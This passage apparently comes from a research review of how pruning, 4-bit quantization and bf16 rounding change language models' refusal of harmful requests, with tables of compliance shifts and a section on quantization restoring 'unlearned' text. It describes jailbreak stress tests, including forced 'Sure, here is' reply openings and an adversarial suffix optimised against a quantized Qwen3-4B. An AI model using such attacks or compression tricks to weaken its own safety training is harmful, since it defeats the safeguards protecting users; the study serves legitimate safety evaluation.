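After magnitude pruning, the model looks much less safe in the first two columns and somewhat safer in the third. The columns differ in their prompts and in how they score broken text. The first method counts a garbled reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase, while a classifier may well label it safe because it contains no usable harmful content. Magnitude pruning had damaged the model in both studies. On RTE, a two-choice inference test where guessing scores about 50%, Chhabra and Khalili measured 54.0%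 after pruning. Li and colleagues measured 56.8%, down from 69.7% before pruning.

The jump from 16% to 60% does not show that the pruned model would comply with most harmful requests in an ordinary chat, because Chhabra and Khalili sent the requests without the markers that normally surround a user's message. In a different test with the markers in place, where the attacker manipulated how the model samples its replies, the attack success rate rose only from 0.6% to 1.0% after magnitude pruning.

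*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts the replies of a Wanda-pruned vision-language model into coherent refusals, incoherent failures and coherent harmful answers. The other two studies merge these outcomes.

| Weights deleted by Wanda | Refusal | Incoherent | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
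| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

Up to 30% sparsity, harmful answers slowly replace refusals. Between 30% and 50%, both become less common because the model increasingly produces nonsense. If every reply without a refusal counts as a successful attack, the success rate rises from 63% to 78% between 10% and 50% sparsity, but if only harmful answers count, it falls from 62% to 56% (own arithmetic). *Beyond Perplexity* likewise warns that poor text quality confounds measures of harmful output at high compression.

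Milder pruning avoids most of this problem. Li and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe replies in 30.4% of cases before pruning. At 20% sparsity, the rate was 28.8% with magnitude pruning, 28.0% with Wanda and 25.7% with SparseGPT. Vicuna-7B gave safe replies to only 5.4% of the prompts before pruning. Pruning 20% of its weights had no measurable effect, and pruning 50% lowered the rate of safe replies to between 1.7% and 3.1%.

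Pruning did not change safety in a consistent direction across their vision-language models. With a safety instruction in the prompt and 50% of the weights deleted, safe replies on one benchmark of harmful requests fell from 82% to between 57% and 59% in LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B but rose from 78% to between 94% and 100% in InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B. On another benchmark, SparseGPT cut Qwen2-VL-7B's safe replies from 93.6% to 60.0%, while magnitude pruning left them at 93.2%. Li and colleagues attribute some gains in safety at high sparsity to a general loss of capability.

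Which weights are pruned can matter even when the number pruned stays the same. Li and colleagues propose a pruning method that keeps the weights that respond most to a safety instruction. At 50% sparsity, 91.6% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies were safe with this method, compared with 73% to 75% with the three standard methods. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) modifies SparseGPT to limit social bias. With the same sparsity pattern, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe replies on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 19.0%, from 26.5% with SparseGPT.

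### Calibration text and the direction of refusal

The closest pruning experiment to the test proposed above for GPTQ, in which harmful requests replace ordinary calibration text, used Wanda. Chhabra and Khalili calibrated it either on general instructions or on harmful requests with the model's refusals. Adversarial-suffix attacks on the pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 24% of the time after calibration on general instructions and 13% after calibration on refusals. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 13% and 4%. The attacks succeeded less often on the unpruned models, at 9% for Llama-2 and 1% for Llama-3. Refusal data seems to have helped, but each model was pruned only once with each kind of text. When Li and colleagues ran their own pruning method six times with different samples of 128 calibration examples, safety scores varied modestly at 20% sparsity and much more at 50%.

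To explain why pruning harms refusal more than quantization does, Chhabra and Khalili propose that pruning causes a larger change in the direction that controls refusal in a model's activations. They compute this direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The direction recomputed after 8-bit quantization had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, compared with 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning.

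This comparison exaggerates the shift. Each model's direction was selected as the best from many layers and token positions, and in most pruned models it came from a different layer or position than in the original. Directions from different layers or positions may differ even within one model. Llama-3 calibrated on general text was the only pruned model that kept the same layer and position, and its cosine was 0.90. The shift also doesn't predict which pruned copy is safer. In both models, calibrating Wanda on refusals gave the lower cosine but the stronger resistance to adversarial suffixes. The much greater length of the pruning error remains a simpler explanation for the gap between pruning and quantization.

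### Random and selected deletions

None of these studies compares refusal after ordinary pruning with refusal after Gaussian noise or a random mask of the same norm, and no other published study seems to. It is therefore unknown whether the direction of pruning error makes it more harmful to refusal than random error. Gong and colleagues' results for noise on small values give some reason to expect a difference, since magnitude pruning changes only those values.

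Deleting a random 7% of the weights would be an especially informative control for 50% magnitude pruning. For Gaussian weights, it matches both the length of the pruning error and its cosine with the weights, so only the choice of weights differs. A second control would double every small weight instead of deleting it, which reverses the error's sign and so separates first-order from second-order effects.

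The closest available result for refusal comes from *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, which compares pruning 30 components identified as critical for safety with pruning random components, both at 50% sparsity. The refusal rates were 32.5% and 32.6%, respectively. At least in that model, pruning the components labeled "safety-critical" was not especially harmful.

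The effect of deleting a few weights can depend heavily on which ones are chosen. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights in three chat models, choosing those that most supported harmful answers and mattered little for harmless ones. This sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks. They then deleted random weights, matching the number in every matrix and the distribution of magnitudes. Over three random draws, harmfulness stayed at the original model's level under all four attack conditions, and general ability did not change.

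Because the magnitudes are matched, this compares selected and random pruning errors of equal length, though for harmful answers rather than refusals. It is weak evidence about ordinary pruning, whose error is far longer. Deleting 0.001% of the weights, if they are of typical size, gives an error of about 0.3% of the weights' norm, compared with 27% for deleting the smallest half (own arithmetic).

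*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which removing 1% to 5% of a model's neurons, selected for their role in safety, substantially weakened its safety training but had little effect on its general abilities. Such targeted removal is the worst-case counterpart of ordinary pruning. If the weights of those neurons are of typical size, the error is 10% to 22% of the norm of the model's weights (own arithmetic), which is smaller than the error from deleting the smallest half of all weights.

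## Refusal in 4-bit chat models compared with noise of equal size

Kaya compared 4-bit rounding with random noise, a comparison that is missing for pruning, in three small chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Rounding changed refusal in the first two, in opposite directions, and Kaya concludes that both changes are specific to the rounding error. The data tie each change to one particular error, but Kaya tried only six random errors per model, too few to establish that a random error would rarely change refusal in the same way.

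### How the study measured refusal

Kaya tested each model in two settings. In the forced start, the model gets one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens (word fragments) of a compliant reply, which it has to continue. The eight tokens come from a copy of the same model with its refusals removed, so the original and its compressed copies all continue the same text. In the free start, the model gets one of 400 jailbreak prompts and writes the whole reply itself. Kaya wrote down the main tests in advance, in dated commits to a private repository rather than in a public registry.

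A larger language model labelled whether each reply complied with the request. In each paired comparison, the original and the compressed copy answer the same prompts, and the statistical test uses only the prompts on which their labels differ. If compression has no net effect, the original should be the one that complied on about half of these prompts. The shift is the difference between the two models' compliance rates.

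Quantization can change many individual labels without measurably changing the overall rate. Kaya used three 8-bit copies as a null comparison because a change that small should not matter. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies' forced-start replies matched the original's word for word, and the label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The rates moved by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. Running the same weights twice gave identical text, so the small weight error caused the label changes. At 4 bits, labels changed about twice as often. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, saw the same pattern in social bias, where up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score.

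The null result at 8 bits is weak evidence about whether rounding error acts like noise, because the error is so small. An 8-bit grid has 255 gaps and a 4-bit grid has 15, so 8-bit errors are 17 times smaller. If the shift is proportional to the error, a 10-point shift at 4 bits becomes 0.6 points at 8 bits, which is too small to detect with 400 prompts (own arithmetic). Eight-bit rounding still changed about 1% of decisions in each of two models for one format tested in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), while rerunning the same software changed none.

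### Two shifts in opposite directions

When the start of its reply was forced, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of prompts before compression and 24.2% after compression to 4 bits. Only the 4-bit model's reply was labeled harmful on 68 prompts, and only the original model's on 33. The difference has a p-value of 0.0019 after correction for multiple tests.

Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand, without seeing whether the original or the 4-bit copy had produced each reply. These labels give Qwen2.5-3B a much larger shift of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge missed many replies that began to comply and then hit the 128-token limit. But the size of the human estimate depends on very few replies. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge's labels differed, and these add only 4.4 points. For the 393 prompts where the judge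 found neither reply harmful, Kaya labelled 25 pairs, so each pair represents about 16 prompts and can move the estimate by 2.8 points. Most of the remaining 15 points must come from about five of those pairs (own arithmetic). The direction of the shift is better supported, because among the pairs on which the judge's labels differed, Kaya marked only the 4-bit reply as harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9.

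When Llama-3.2-3B generated its replies from the first word, it complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts before compression and 34.8% at 4 bits. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. The drop almost disappeared when Kaya forced replies to the same prompts to begin with "Sure, here is", so on these prompts the drop depended on Llama generating its own opening words.

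The 4-bit Llama was not better at recognising harm. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, up from 9.5%, but refused plain safe requests about as often as before. Kaya had not preregistered the jailbreak-style test, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original on the 200 prompts Kaya used for development. On the 400 held-out prompts, the increase was 3.8 points, which is not significant after correction. Llama's drop in compliance also shrank on the held-out prompts, from 14.5 points to 10.3, but it remained significant.

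At 4 bits, Llama's likelihood fell the least of the three models, but its free-start shift was the largest, so a general loss of ability does not explain the pattern.

### The real error against its controls

Kaya then built the controls described earlier for the two models that had shifted. The table gives the change in compliance from the original model, in percentage points.

| Weight change | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
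|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit model | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, stored in 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Three shuffles | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

In both models, the shift in compliance grows steadily with the size of the error and reverses when the error's sign is flipped, though neither model with the flipped error differs significantly from the original. Half the difference between the effects of the real and flipped errors is +4.6 points in Qwen and −7.0 in Llama, and both intervals exclude zero. Most of each shift therefore depends on the error's direction. At half its size, Llama's error still lowered compliance by 5.8 points but raised loss on harmless text by only 0.005 nats per token, so a developer who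 checked only perplexity would probably miss the change.

Kaya calls a shift rounding-specific if the mirror clearly reverses it, or if the average over the six random controls is indistinguishable from zero and the real error clearly differs from that average. Both models meet the second condition. In Qwen, the random controls average +0.4 points and the real error differs from that average by +5.8 points. In Llama, the average is −1.1 points and the difference is −9.1 points.

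A random error can also meet this condition. Llama's first shuffle lowered compliance by 7.3 points. The other five random controls average +0.1, so the shuffle differs from them by 7.4 points, and under the same rule its shift would count as specific to that shuffle (own arithmetic). In three of the six random builds of Llama, the 95% interval for the change in compliance excludes zero; compliance fell in two and rose in one. If a vendor had shipped any of these three as its compressed model, an audit would have reported a change in refusal.

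The mirror and scaling tests do not help here either, because a fixed random error with a first-order effect would also pass both. The very small p-values show that this build of Llama behaves differently from the original and would do so on other prompts of the same kind, but they do not measure how often a random error would do the same.

### Whether the real error lies outside the random range

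In both models, the real error had a larger effect than any of the six random ones. If the real error were another random draw, it would have the largest effect one time in seven, or 14%. The chance of this happening in both models would be about 2% if the models were independent and Kaya had picked them without looking at the results.

But Kaya ran the full set of controls on these two of the six combinations of model and setting because they had already shown a shift. If the real error were an ordinary random draw in all six, it would be the most extreme of seven in at least two of them about 21% of the time (own arithmetic, treating the six as independent). Using new prompts for the Llama test protects against a lucky choice of prompts, but it does not remove this problem, because the new prompts test the same weight error that stood out on the old ones.

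In Llama, the random draws have a standard deviation of 5.0 points. If such effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of further random draws should land between −15.0 and +12.8, and the real shift of −10.3 is well inside that range. In Qwen, the standard deviation is 2.1 points and the range is −5.4 to +6.2. The real 4-bit model is right at the edge of that range. The real error stored in 16-bit weights is a fairer comparison, because the controls are stored that way too, and it is inside the range at +4.8 (own arithmetic from Kaya's results).

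These ranges are much wider than Kaya's interval for the difference between real and random error, which runs from −12.3 to −5.9 in Llama. Kaya's intervals come from resampling the prompts while keeping the same six random draws. They show that the real error differs from the average of those six, but the question here is whether a seventh draw could differ from that average by as much.

The two models probably need different remedies. Judging by the width of Kaya's intervals, the limited number of prompts could account for about two-thirds of the variance among Qwen's random draws but only a sixth of it among Llama's (rough own estimate). More prompts would make the comparison more precise for Qwen, where the true spread may be small enough to make the real error unusual. Llama's draws really do differ from one another, so only more draws would help. With 19 random draws, a real error that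 behaved like another random draw would have a one in 20 chance of being the most extreme. Each step of Kaya's experiments took about half an hour on one Apple M2 Pro computer, so building, running and judging 13 extra draws for each model might take about 40 hours in total (own estimate).

Llama's random controls also split by type, with all three shuffles lowering compliance and all three Gaussian draws raising it. A split this complete would happen by chance one time in ten. A shuffle partly depends on the real error because it rearranges errors within a group of 64 weights and leaves their sum unchanged, which preserves about 1/64 of the squared error (own arithmetic). If refusal in Llama is sensitive to those sums, the shuffles would share some of the real effect. Kaya acknowledges that the shuffles lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 points, almost half the real shift.

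The results on ordinary text are clearer, at least for Llama. The six random controls raised the loss on harmless replies by 0.061 to 0.069 nats per token, while the real error raised it by only 0.038, about ten of the controls' standard deviations below their average (own arithmetic). On this measure, Llama's rounding error is milder than a typical random error. Shuffling removed the difference, so it depended on which weight received which error and not just on the error sizes. In Qwen, the real error raised the loss by 0.144, within the random range of 0.138 to 0.180. Llama's error was evidently unusual in its effect on text but not in its effect on refusal.

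Despite this uncertainty, the real error is far closer to random noise than to the worst case. The part of the shift that reverses with the error's sign is about 2.2 times the standard deviation of a random draw in Qwen and 1.4 times in Llama. For the worst direction, this ratio would be about 55,000 to first order. It is still unclear whether the real errors have a slightly larger effect than random noise.

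### Other quantizers on the same two models

Some further evidence comes from the real rounding errors of other compressors. Kaya ran several, including MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, and Q4_K_M, the llama.cpp software's mixed format. The table gives the shift in compliance in percentage points.

| Compressor | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
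| Round-to-nearest, groups of 32 | +4.1 | not given |
| Mixed 4 and 6 bits | +8.0 | not given |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Six of these eleven shifts are larger than any shift the random controls produced in the same model. If each compressor's error were a random draw, we would expect one or two (own arithmetic). This is the study's best evidence that real rounding errors move refusal more than noise does, but overlap between the compressors' errors weakens it. The mixed recipe leaves most of Qwen's matrices exactly as they are in the default build. Groups of 32 also share errors with groups of 64, because a half-group that contains both the smallest and the largest weight of the full group gets the same grid. This should happen for about a quarter of the weights (own arithmetic).

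In Llama, GPTQ's error has a typical cosine of 0.32 with the round-to-nearest error and is about 19% longer. If refusal responds in proportion to the error, the part GPTQ shares with round-to-nearest should alone shift compliance by −3.9 points, and Kaya measured −5.2. For MXFP4, whose cosine with round-to-nearest is 0.07, the same calculation gives −0.9, but the measured shift was −16.0 (both predictions are own arithmetic). MXFP4's error is 27% longer than the controls, which is too small a difference to explain a shift more than twice as large as any of theirs. The round-to-nearest and MXFP4 errors therefore both made Llama much less compliant, although they are almost unrelated.

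This could mean that rounding errors in Llama share a property that noise lacks. If so, the errors from AWQ and Q4_K_M lack it too, since neither method changed Llama's refusal rate significantly. MXFP4 and Q4_K_M also had no significant effect on Qwen's. The number of bits doesn't explain Q4_K_M's result on Qwen, because round-to-nearest with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and did shift Qwen's refusal rate. Q4_K_M did change the labels on 15.8% of Qwen's prompts and 11.5% of Llama's, but the changes roughly cancelled out.

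### The refusal direction inside the model

Kaya examined whether rounding weakens refusal by moving the models' activations back along the refusal direction. If so, builds that move them further back should comply more.

In the default 4-bit builds, the activations moved in the expected direction, by −0.80 in Qwen, which became more compliant, and by +0.13 in Llama, which became less compliant. But one Gaussian control moved Qwen's activations by −0.66 without making it more compliant. Qwen's 4-bit build also moved them further in the free start, by −1.42, where its behaviour did not change. Across 15 builds of Qwen, the correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44, which is not significant. Across 14 builds of Llama, it was −0.54, which is barely significant. The Llama build with twice the real error had the largest behavioural shift, but its activations moved in the opposite direction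 to the one expected.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, also found the refusal direction uninformative. After AWQ or GPTQ quantization, the recomputed direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original in every model, including those whose refusal had collapsed.

### Noise models of refusal

Gong and colleagues tested how noise affects general ability by measuring how well four models predicted the last word of a passage, using four random seeds for each kind of noise. Noise did more damage than rounding in their LLaMA models, as it did to the likelihood of Llama-3.2-3B. These results offer little guidance on refusal, because any disturbance mostly makes word prediction worse but can either increase or decrease refusal.

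Razan and Shivam (2026) did study refusal. According to Kaya, they compared real 4-bit error with isotropic weight noise, which favours no direction, and measured the model's preference between refusing and complying at the first token of the reply. The noise model predicted fewer flips than actually occurred, and the refusals that were lost were those where the original model's preference for refusing was weakest. This is some evidence against treating rounding error as noise. Like Kaya's study, though, it covers only particular builds, and the noise model may have predicted too few flips because of its assumptions about how flips arise.

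One such assumption is that prompts receive independent noise. A single weight error, random or not, pushes similar prompts the same way. If the original model complies about half the time, zero-mean noise drawn separately for each prompt would give a roughly even split between new refusals and new compliances. Llama's split was 54 to 13. A formula of this type can therefore fail even when the weight error is perfectly random. Such a formula can also overpredict flips. The one in *The Vulnerability Window* did so for reward models, which score replies with a single number, although it badly underpredicted flips for one Qwen model acting as a judge. Nearly all the reward-model flips occurred on comparisons whose original margin was less than twice the noise scale.

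Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied 16 models and, by Kaya's account, found that quantization shrinks decision margins instead of adding random noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear. Shrinkage alone cannot reverse a yes-or-no decision, since a margin that shrinks from 4 to 3 keeps its sign, but it could make the decision easier for any remaining noise or bias to reverse.

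Shrinkage does not fit Kaya's two shifts very well. If it were a model's general response to a disturbance of that size, the reversed error would cause it too, and it would appear in the part of the shift that keeps its sign when the error is reversed. That part is +1.6 points in Qwen (own arithmetic) and −3.3 in Llama, each less than half the size of the part that reverses. This argument does not rule out shrinkage that depends on the direction of the error.

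### Audits of other models

Some broader audits find that ordinary quantization increases refusal, while others find that it decreases refusal. Such mixed results would be expected if each quantized build has its own error. The audits did not test noise of the same size as the quantization error, so they cannot separate the effect of the error's direction from that of its size.

Kadadekar tested six models in up to eight compressed formats. In seven of 11 builds made with AWQ and GPTQ, which are calibrated 4-bit methods, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while a measure of text quality stayed the same or improved. None of the six Q4_K_M builds changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, which matches Kaya's result for that format.

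The two studies report different results for Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar reports that refusal fell by 22.7 points with AWQ and 20.9 with GPTQ. In Kaya's free start, AWQ made no significant difference and GPTQ made the model comply less. The prompts differed, and the compressed models may have differed too, because the error from each method depends on the calibration text and software. Losses in so many builds are hard to explain by random perturbations of equal size, which should raise refusal about as often as they lower it, but some of those builds may have had larger errors. Kadadekar found that neurons responding differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as others, but this was true of both safe and dangerous builds.

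Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reach a milder conclusion. They tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures, where a higher temperature makes token choice more random. With 4-bit AWQ, attacks succeeded no more often than before quantization in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperature made individual decisions much less stable even where average attack success barely changed. Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

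Even within one model, compliance with unsafe requests may rise or fall depending on the quantization method. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) measured how often Qwen3-4B fulfilled unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. The rate was 14.7% before compression, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with plain 4-bit rounding. With 300 prompts, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points if the samples are treated as independent (own arithmetic), so neither change is clear on its own. The increase with plain rounding has more support. In their second test, which used 426 prompts and a different judge, the rate rose from 35.9% to 44.1%. Kaya's 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B also complied more on the same benchmark, by 3.8 points.

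Quantization, like heavy pruning, can make a model appear to refuse less when it has actually become less coherent. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, plain 4-bit rounding raised the fulfilment rate from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of the replies had become repetitive and incoherent.

Because a build's error is fixed, an attacker can search for prompts on which it does the most harm. Agnihotri and colleagues optimised a 20-token suffix to make the 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply while the original refused. On held-out prompts, the suffix widened the compliance gap between the two models from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the original refused more often. The 4-bit model's harmful compliance rose only slightly.

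## Whether rounding erases small fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning adds a weight change D, the fine-tuning delta, to the model it starts from. Much safety training is fine-tuning. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured the deltas of several released models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones, typically moved the weights by 0.01% to 0.1% of their norm. Ordinary 4-bit rounding moves them by about 9%.

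If rounding sent the original weights W and the fine-tuned weights W + D to the same grid values, compression would undo the safety training completely. The fine-tuned model's rounding error would be E − D, where E is the original model's rounding error. The −D term would exactly reverse the safety training, and a random error of the same size would almost never contain such a term.

### Forgotten text that came back

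The best-known evidence for such erasure comes from machine unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove what a model learned from particular texts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested for it on MUSE, a benchmark in which the texts to forget are BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. A verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage from those texts matches the original, and a knowledge score measures how well the model answers questions about them. Utility is the knowledge score on related texts that the model should remember.

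They used two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent (GA) lowers the likelihood of the texts to forget, and negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers it relative to the original model. To protect utility, they combined each method with either further training on the texts to keep or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on them. The table gives scores before and after 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization.

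| Model | Verbatim, news | Knowledge, news | Utility, news | Verbatim, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 | 99.8 → 85.3 |
| GA, further training | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 | 0.0 → 17.9 |
| GA, penalty | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 | 13.0 → 75.6 |
| NPO, further training | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 | 0.4 → 66.0 |
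| NPO, penalty | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 | 12.4 → 70.9 |
| Never trained on the texts | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 | 14.3 → 13.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report that these four methods left 21% of the targeted knowledge in the model at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The 83% seems to be relative to the quantized original. For GA with a penalty, they say that 89% of the knowledge in the books returned, which matches 75.6 divided by the quantized original's 85.3. Relative to the unquantized original, the two forget scores average 23% before quantization and 62% after (own arithmetic), which is still a large recovery.

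On the news articles, the quantized unlearned models score almost the same as the quantized original. Quantization also raises their utility, although it lowers the original's. GPTQ and AWQ give nearly the same scores as round-to-nearest, and 8-bit rounding has little effect.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to small weight updates. Unlearning uses low learning rates, 10⁻⁵ in these runs, so most weights stay in the same rounding interval and the quantized models before and after unlearning are nearly identical. By their formula, an 8-bit step is 16 times smaller than a 4-bit step, so more updates cross a boundary. The 8-bit result fits this explanation, but it would also fit any other in which smaller rounding errors have smaller effects. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation, that updates smaller than half a step often leave a weight in its old interval.

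### A follow-up with low-rank adapters

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) accept this explanation in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* and try to make the updates larger. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to each weight matrix. LoRA allows higher learning rates, and they used 10⁻⁴ or 7 × 10⁻⁴. They merged the adapters into Llama-2-7B before rounding, so the quantizer acted on ordinary full matrices.

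At 4 bits, LoRA raised utility from 50.17 to 58.10 for NPO with further training on the books, and from 40.06 to 44.82 for GA with further training on the news. In the most stable case, NPO with a penalty on the books, quantization changed the verbatim score from 16.76 to 17.03, the knowledge score from 26.48 to 24.33, and utility from 41.82 to 42.02.

LoRA also improved a privacy measure, which is zero when an attacker can recognise the forgotten texts no better than in a model that never saw them. For the books, using GA with a penalty, LoRA moved the 4-bit value from −25.68 to −5.86. But LoRA was better on this measure even before quantization, when the values were −24.66 without it and −3.67 with it. LoRA was sometimes worse at forgetting. For the news, using NPO with further training, the 4-bit verbatim score was 37.78 with LoRA and 23.91 without it.

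The baselines without LoRA are more informative about erasure, because they barely show the recovery that LoRA should prevent. Across four methods, two collections and two forget scores, quantization lowered 13 of the 16 scores, left two at zero and raised one by a single point. The clearest case is GA with further training on the books. Its verbatim score stayed at 0.00 after 4-bit rounding, while the quantized original model scored 94.78. If rounding had given the two models the same weights, their scores would have been equal.

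Some of these baselines had forgotten little, so there was little to recover. GA with further training, for example, scored 52.15 on verbatim news before quantization, against 56.85 for the original. This caveat does not apply to the two scores of zero.

### How far a small update survives

The boundary explanation covers the weights whose rounded values stay the same, but leaves out how far the other rounded values move. Suppose a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its rounding interval, and fine-tuning changes it by d, where |d| is smaller than the step s. The weight crosses a boundary if it started within |d| of the boundary in the direction of the change. This happens with probability |d|/s and changes the rounded value by a full step, s. The average change is therefore s × |d|/s = |d| in the direction of d, so rounding preserves the update on average.

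For an update of 1% of a step, 99% of the rounded weights do not change. The other 1% move 100 times as far as fine-tuning moved them. Let D_Q be the difference between the two rounded models. Three quantities describe how it relates to D:

- The projection D_Q·D/‖D‖² is 1 on average, so the rounded change contains the whole update.
- The squared length is s|d| per weight where the original update has d², so D_Q is 10 times as long as D.
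- The cosine between D_Q and D is √(|d|/s), or 0.1.

Rounding therefore adds an error that is almost ten times as long as the update and unrelated to it. Over ten million weights, this error would typically change the projection by only 0.3% by chance (own arithmetic). The update would seem destroyed if judged only by the cosine, and unchanged if judged only by the projection.

Zhang and colleagues state that an update to a weight must exceed the quantization step to change the rounded weight. Under the derivation, an update that large always changes the rounded weight, but smaller ones often do too. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures survival as the share of updates that are at least half a step. By that measure, none of an update of 1% of a step survives, although 1% of the rounded weights change and rounding preserves the projection.

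The derivation fails when the step is so coarse that weights cluster around the middle of one interval. For Gaussian weights, the surviving share of the projection is the step times the sum of the weight densities at all interval boundaries. This share is 99% for a step of two standard deviations, 78% for three, 43% for four and 5% for six (own calculation). A typical group of 64 weights has a step of about 0.32 standard deviations, so it loses almost none of the projection. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues use, the step is an eighth of the largest weight, so a step of four standard deviations would require an outlier of 32 standard deviations. Such a group would also have 95% of its weights rounded to zero. Erasure is possible in a few such groups, but a model made mostly of them would hardly work.

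An update can also fail if the extra error affects the model more than the update does. Shiromani's measurements allow a rough check. Shiromani divides an update's effect on the model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, by the effect of random weight changes of the same length. The ratio is 1,452 for the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B, which moved the weights by 0.085%. In a typical group of 64 weights, this update is about 0.27% of a rounding step, so the extra error has about 375 times the update's squared length. If the extra error acts randomly, the update's effect is still about four times as large as the error's (own estimate from the quadratic formula).

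The whole rounding error has a norm 9% of that of the weights. Its squared length is about 11,000 times that of this DPO update, and it would change the token probabilities about eight times as much (own estimate). Even if the update survives in the weights, rounding can therefore disturb the model's output more than the training did. Most of that disturbance would also occur in the original model and may not affect the trained behaviour, but the update's survival doesn't guarantee that the behaviour survives.

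### Weights that already lie on the grid

If the starting weight is already one of the allowed values, it sits in the middle of its interval, half a step from either boundary, so rounding cancels every update smaller than half a step. Where all updates are that small, the error is exactly −D and its cosine with the update is −1. An update of 1% of a step therefore loses its whole projection, whereas it would keep all of it if the weights were spread over their intervals.

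Rounding can erase small weight updates at every step of training. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16 (bf16), keeps eight significant bits, so it cannot record a change smaller than 1/512 of a weight. Training software normally adds updates to a 32-bit copy of the weights, where they accumulate. Without that copy, each update is added to a weight already rounded to bf16, and rounding the result may cancel the update. A hundred updates in the same direction, each 1% of the gap between adjacent bf16 values, would move a weight by the full gap in the 32-bit copy but leave it unchanged in bf16.

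Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured how often rounding erases weight updates in models that control robots. Every 100 training steps, Singh counted the weights whose stored value didn't change after an update. In SmolVLA with all trainable weights in bf16, rounding erased 79% to 99% of updates at the default learning rate, and 96% to 99.95% at a tenth of that rate. With a 32-bit copy of the weights, at most 0.2% stayed unchanged in a step.

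The larger model π0.5 succeeded on 97.7% of simulated tasks after training with the copy and on 89.0% without it. At a tenth of the learning rate, the figures were 80.9% and 5.1%, although even the model with the copy was undertrained at that rate. The drop in success was hard to predict from the training loss, which ended at 0.19 with the copy and 0.25 without. Singh did not separate the effect of the erased updates from that of the optimizer's running averages, which also lose precision without the copy.

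A larger accumulated update can survive one rounding at the end. Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B with a 32-bit copy of the weights and rounded the result to bf16. About 48% of the weights returned to their starting values, but the ratio of the update's effect to that of random changes moved by only 3%. Training Qwen2.5-0.5B directly in bf16 did more harm. It froze 36% to 99% of the weights, depending on the learning rate, and lowered the same ratio by a factor of 1.8 to 7.3.

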